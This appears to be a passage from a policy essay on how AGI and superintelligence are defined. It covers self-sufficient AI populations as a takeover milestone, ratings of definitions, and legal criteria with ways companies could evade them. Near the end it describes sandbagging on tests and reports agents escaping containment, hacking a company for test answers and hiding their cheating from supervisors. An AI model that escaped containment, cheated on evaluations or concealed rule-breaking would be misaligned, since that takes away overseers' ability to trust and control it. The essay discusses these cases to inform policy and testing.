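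- **Fully automated AI research**, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- **AI as adaptable as people**, which could lead to huge and permanent job losses.
- **Self-sufficient AI**, which would no longer need people for energy or chips and could therefore do without them.
- **AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status**, which should change how people treat it.

A system could meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a factory that makes its own chips might use no adaptable AI. Each criterion also calls for a different response. A labour ministry, for instance, has no special reason to care whether AI is conscious.

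A commenter on Toner's essay doubted that "superintelligence" would stay useful, because misleading definitions of it were already appearing. The Sanders and Casar bill partly supports this doubt. It applies the word to AI that merely matches people, which would make superintelligence overlap with the range of things people call AGI.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, has worked out the idea of self-sufficiency in the most detail. She proposes forecasting a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house them. Eventually they would need new science as old materials ran out. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years,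 and is more likely than not within ten.

This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AIs could run power stations but people still ran them all, the AIs might not survive without people. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether AIs could replace them.

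Her milestone suits her purpose of studying whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she warns against waiting for it before taking precautions. A superhuman AI researcher in a data centre could be extremely dangerous without knowing how to mine raw materials such as quartz, and AIs might seize control while still relying on people for physical work.

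### Who may set and change a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a procedure for judging whether a definition is fit to settle public claims about AGI, rather than another definition or set of milestones. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five questions: whether it has a test that competent people could agree on, fixes the required breadth in advance, specifies how autonomous the AI must be, identifies the standard of comparison, and keeps its meaning over time.

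| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
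| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Many announcements that AGI has arrived rely on the loosest definition in the table. Aguilera Briones uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the loosest definition supports this claim. It uses Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult but omits their requirement to test all ten abilities.

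A separate audit of power records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rule. The audit has no score, because an author's stake in a definition doesn't make it false. In the Microsoft and OpenAI case, the audit shows that the 2025 panel took part of the certification away from OpenAI but gave the public no way to inspect the full terms or appeal.

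Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that adopt other people's definitions. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, though they produce about 6.6% of the world's output. Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their clause when it no longer suited them, but a government that copies a laboratory's threshold into its own law has no say when the laboratory revises it. The paper proposes that a country can adopt a foreign standard as long as it keeps enough expertise to question the standard, certify systems itself and refuse later changes. This is cheaper than building a national AI industry.

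The paper acknowledges a weakness in its ratings. One person chose the definitions, wrote the questions and gave the scores, and nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. The audit is still useful because there is usually a record of who certifies a threshold.

### Keeping the public's attention

A list of milestones might be more accurate than "AGI" but attract less attention. Voters can remember one dramatic word more easily than "AI can now do the work of an entry-level remote researcher". President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would say "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. People with something to sell will keep using the dramatic words even if experts stop.

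Cotra and Toner answer that abstract definitions are duller than concrete ones. Cotra complains that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore listeners, who interpret them in very different ways. Cotra finds it easier to picture a world in which machines could carry on for centuries after every human had died. Toner suggests equally vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

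A drawback of vivid milestones is that the most vivid tend to come last. A public watching for tenfold growth in energy will not notice an AI company handing over its research to AI. But Casar, a congressman, posted "Ban RSI" as a slogan, though few voters would have recognised the abbreviation a year before. That is a fairly good sign that a technical milestone can get attention early.

A legal criterion also doesn't have to use the same word as the public campaign behind it. People campaign for clean air, while the law sets separate limits for ozone, lead and fine particles. A campaign about superintelligence could likewise produce separate rules for automated research, weapons design and hacking. Legislators create problems when they put the campaign's word into the rule itself and attach a prison sentence to it.

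### Choosing a criterion for each use

Aguilera Briones distinguishes several purposes a definition can serve, which have different requirements. A definition used to settle legal claims has to be precise. One used to trigger safety measures should apply early, even if that causes some false alarms. One used for forecasting has to follow a measurable trend. The contracts and rules of 2025 and 2026 suggest the following criteria for each purpose, along with ways a company might try to evade them.

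| Use | Suitable criterion | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety precautions at an AI company | Ability to do AI research, tested before internal use | Test a weaker version of the model |
| Criminal law | Specific conduct, such as AI starting training runs without approval | Split one large run into several small ones |
| Payments between companies | Dates, caps and audited revenue | Move income from one year to another |
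| Planning for unemployment | Tests on a sample of jobs, alongside employment figures | Prepare the AI for the jobs in the sample |
| Long-range forecasts of AI takeover | A self-sufficient AI population | Keep a few people in token jobs |

Ability-based criteria are the easiest for a company to evade through training. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions that resemble an official test and normally on everything else. Evaluators can respond by training the model a little further on the same kind of task and retesting it, since a hidden ability tends to return much faster than a new one develops. The Sanders and Casar bill's language on easy modification would cover such a model. It would be less effective against a company that split one general system into 20 specialists, each able to do only one kind of work, and sold them behind a single interface. To cover that case,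 a law would have to treat everything behind the interface as one system.

Models may also interfere with tests on their own initiative. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and they tried to hide their cheating. A company could therefore report an incorrect test result in good faith.

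Companies can more easily get around criteria based on acceleration through careful reporting. Suppose a rule takes effect when a company's AI progress is twice as fast as in the previous year, and its progress speeds up by 40% every year. The company never triggers the rule, even though after five years it is progressing more than five times as fast as at the start (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with 2024, prevents this, but it becomes harder to use as fewer researchers remember how long tasks took without AI.

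A company could also describe its AI as an assistant to the employee who signs off on its work, or attribute faster progress to new chips. Outsiders can challenge such claims only if they can see the company's records. A law with a self-improvement threshold would therefore need to give inspectors a right to see those records, including when AI started each experiment and when, if ever, a person looked at it.
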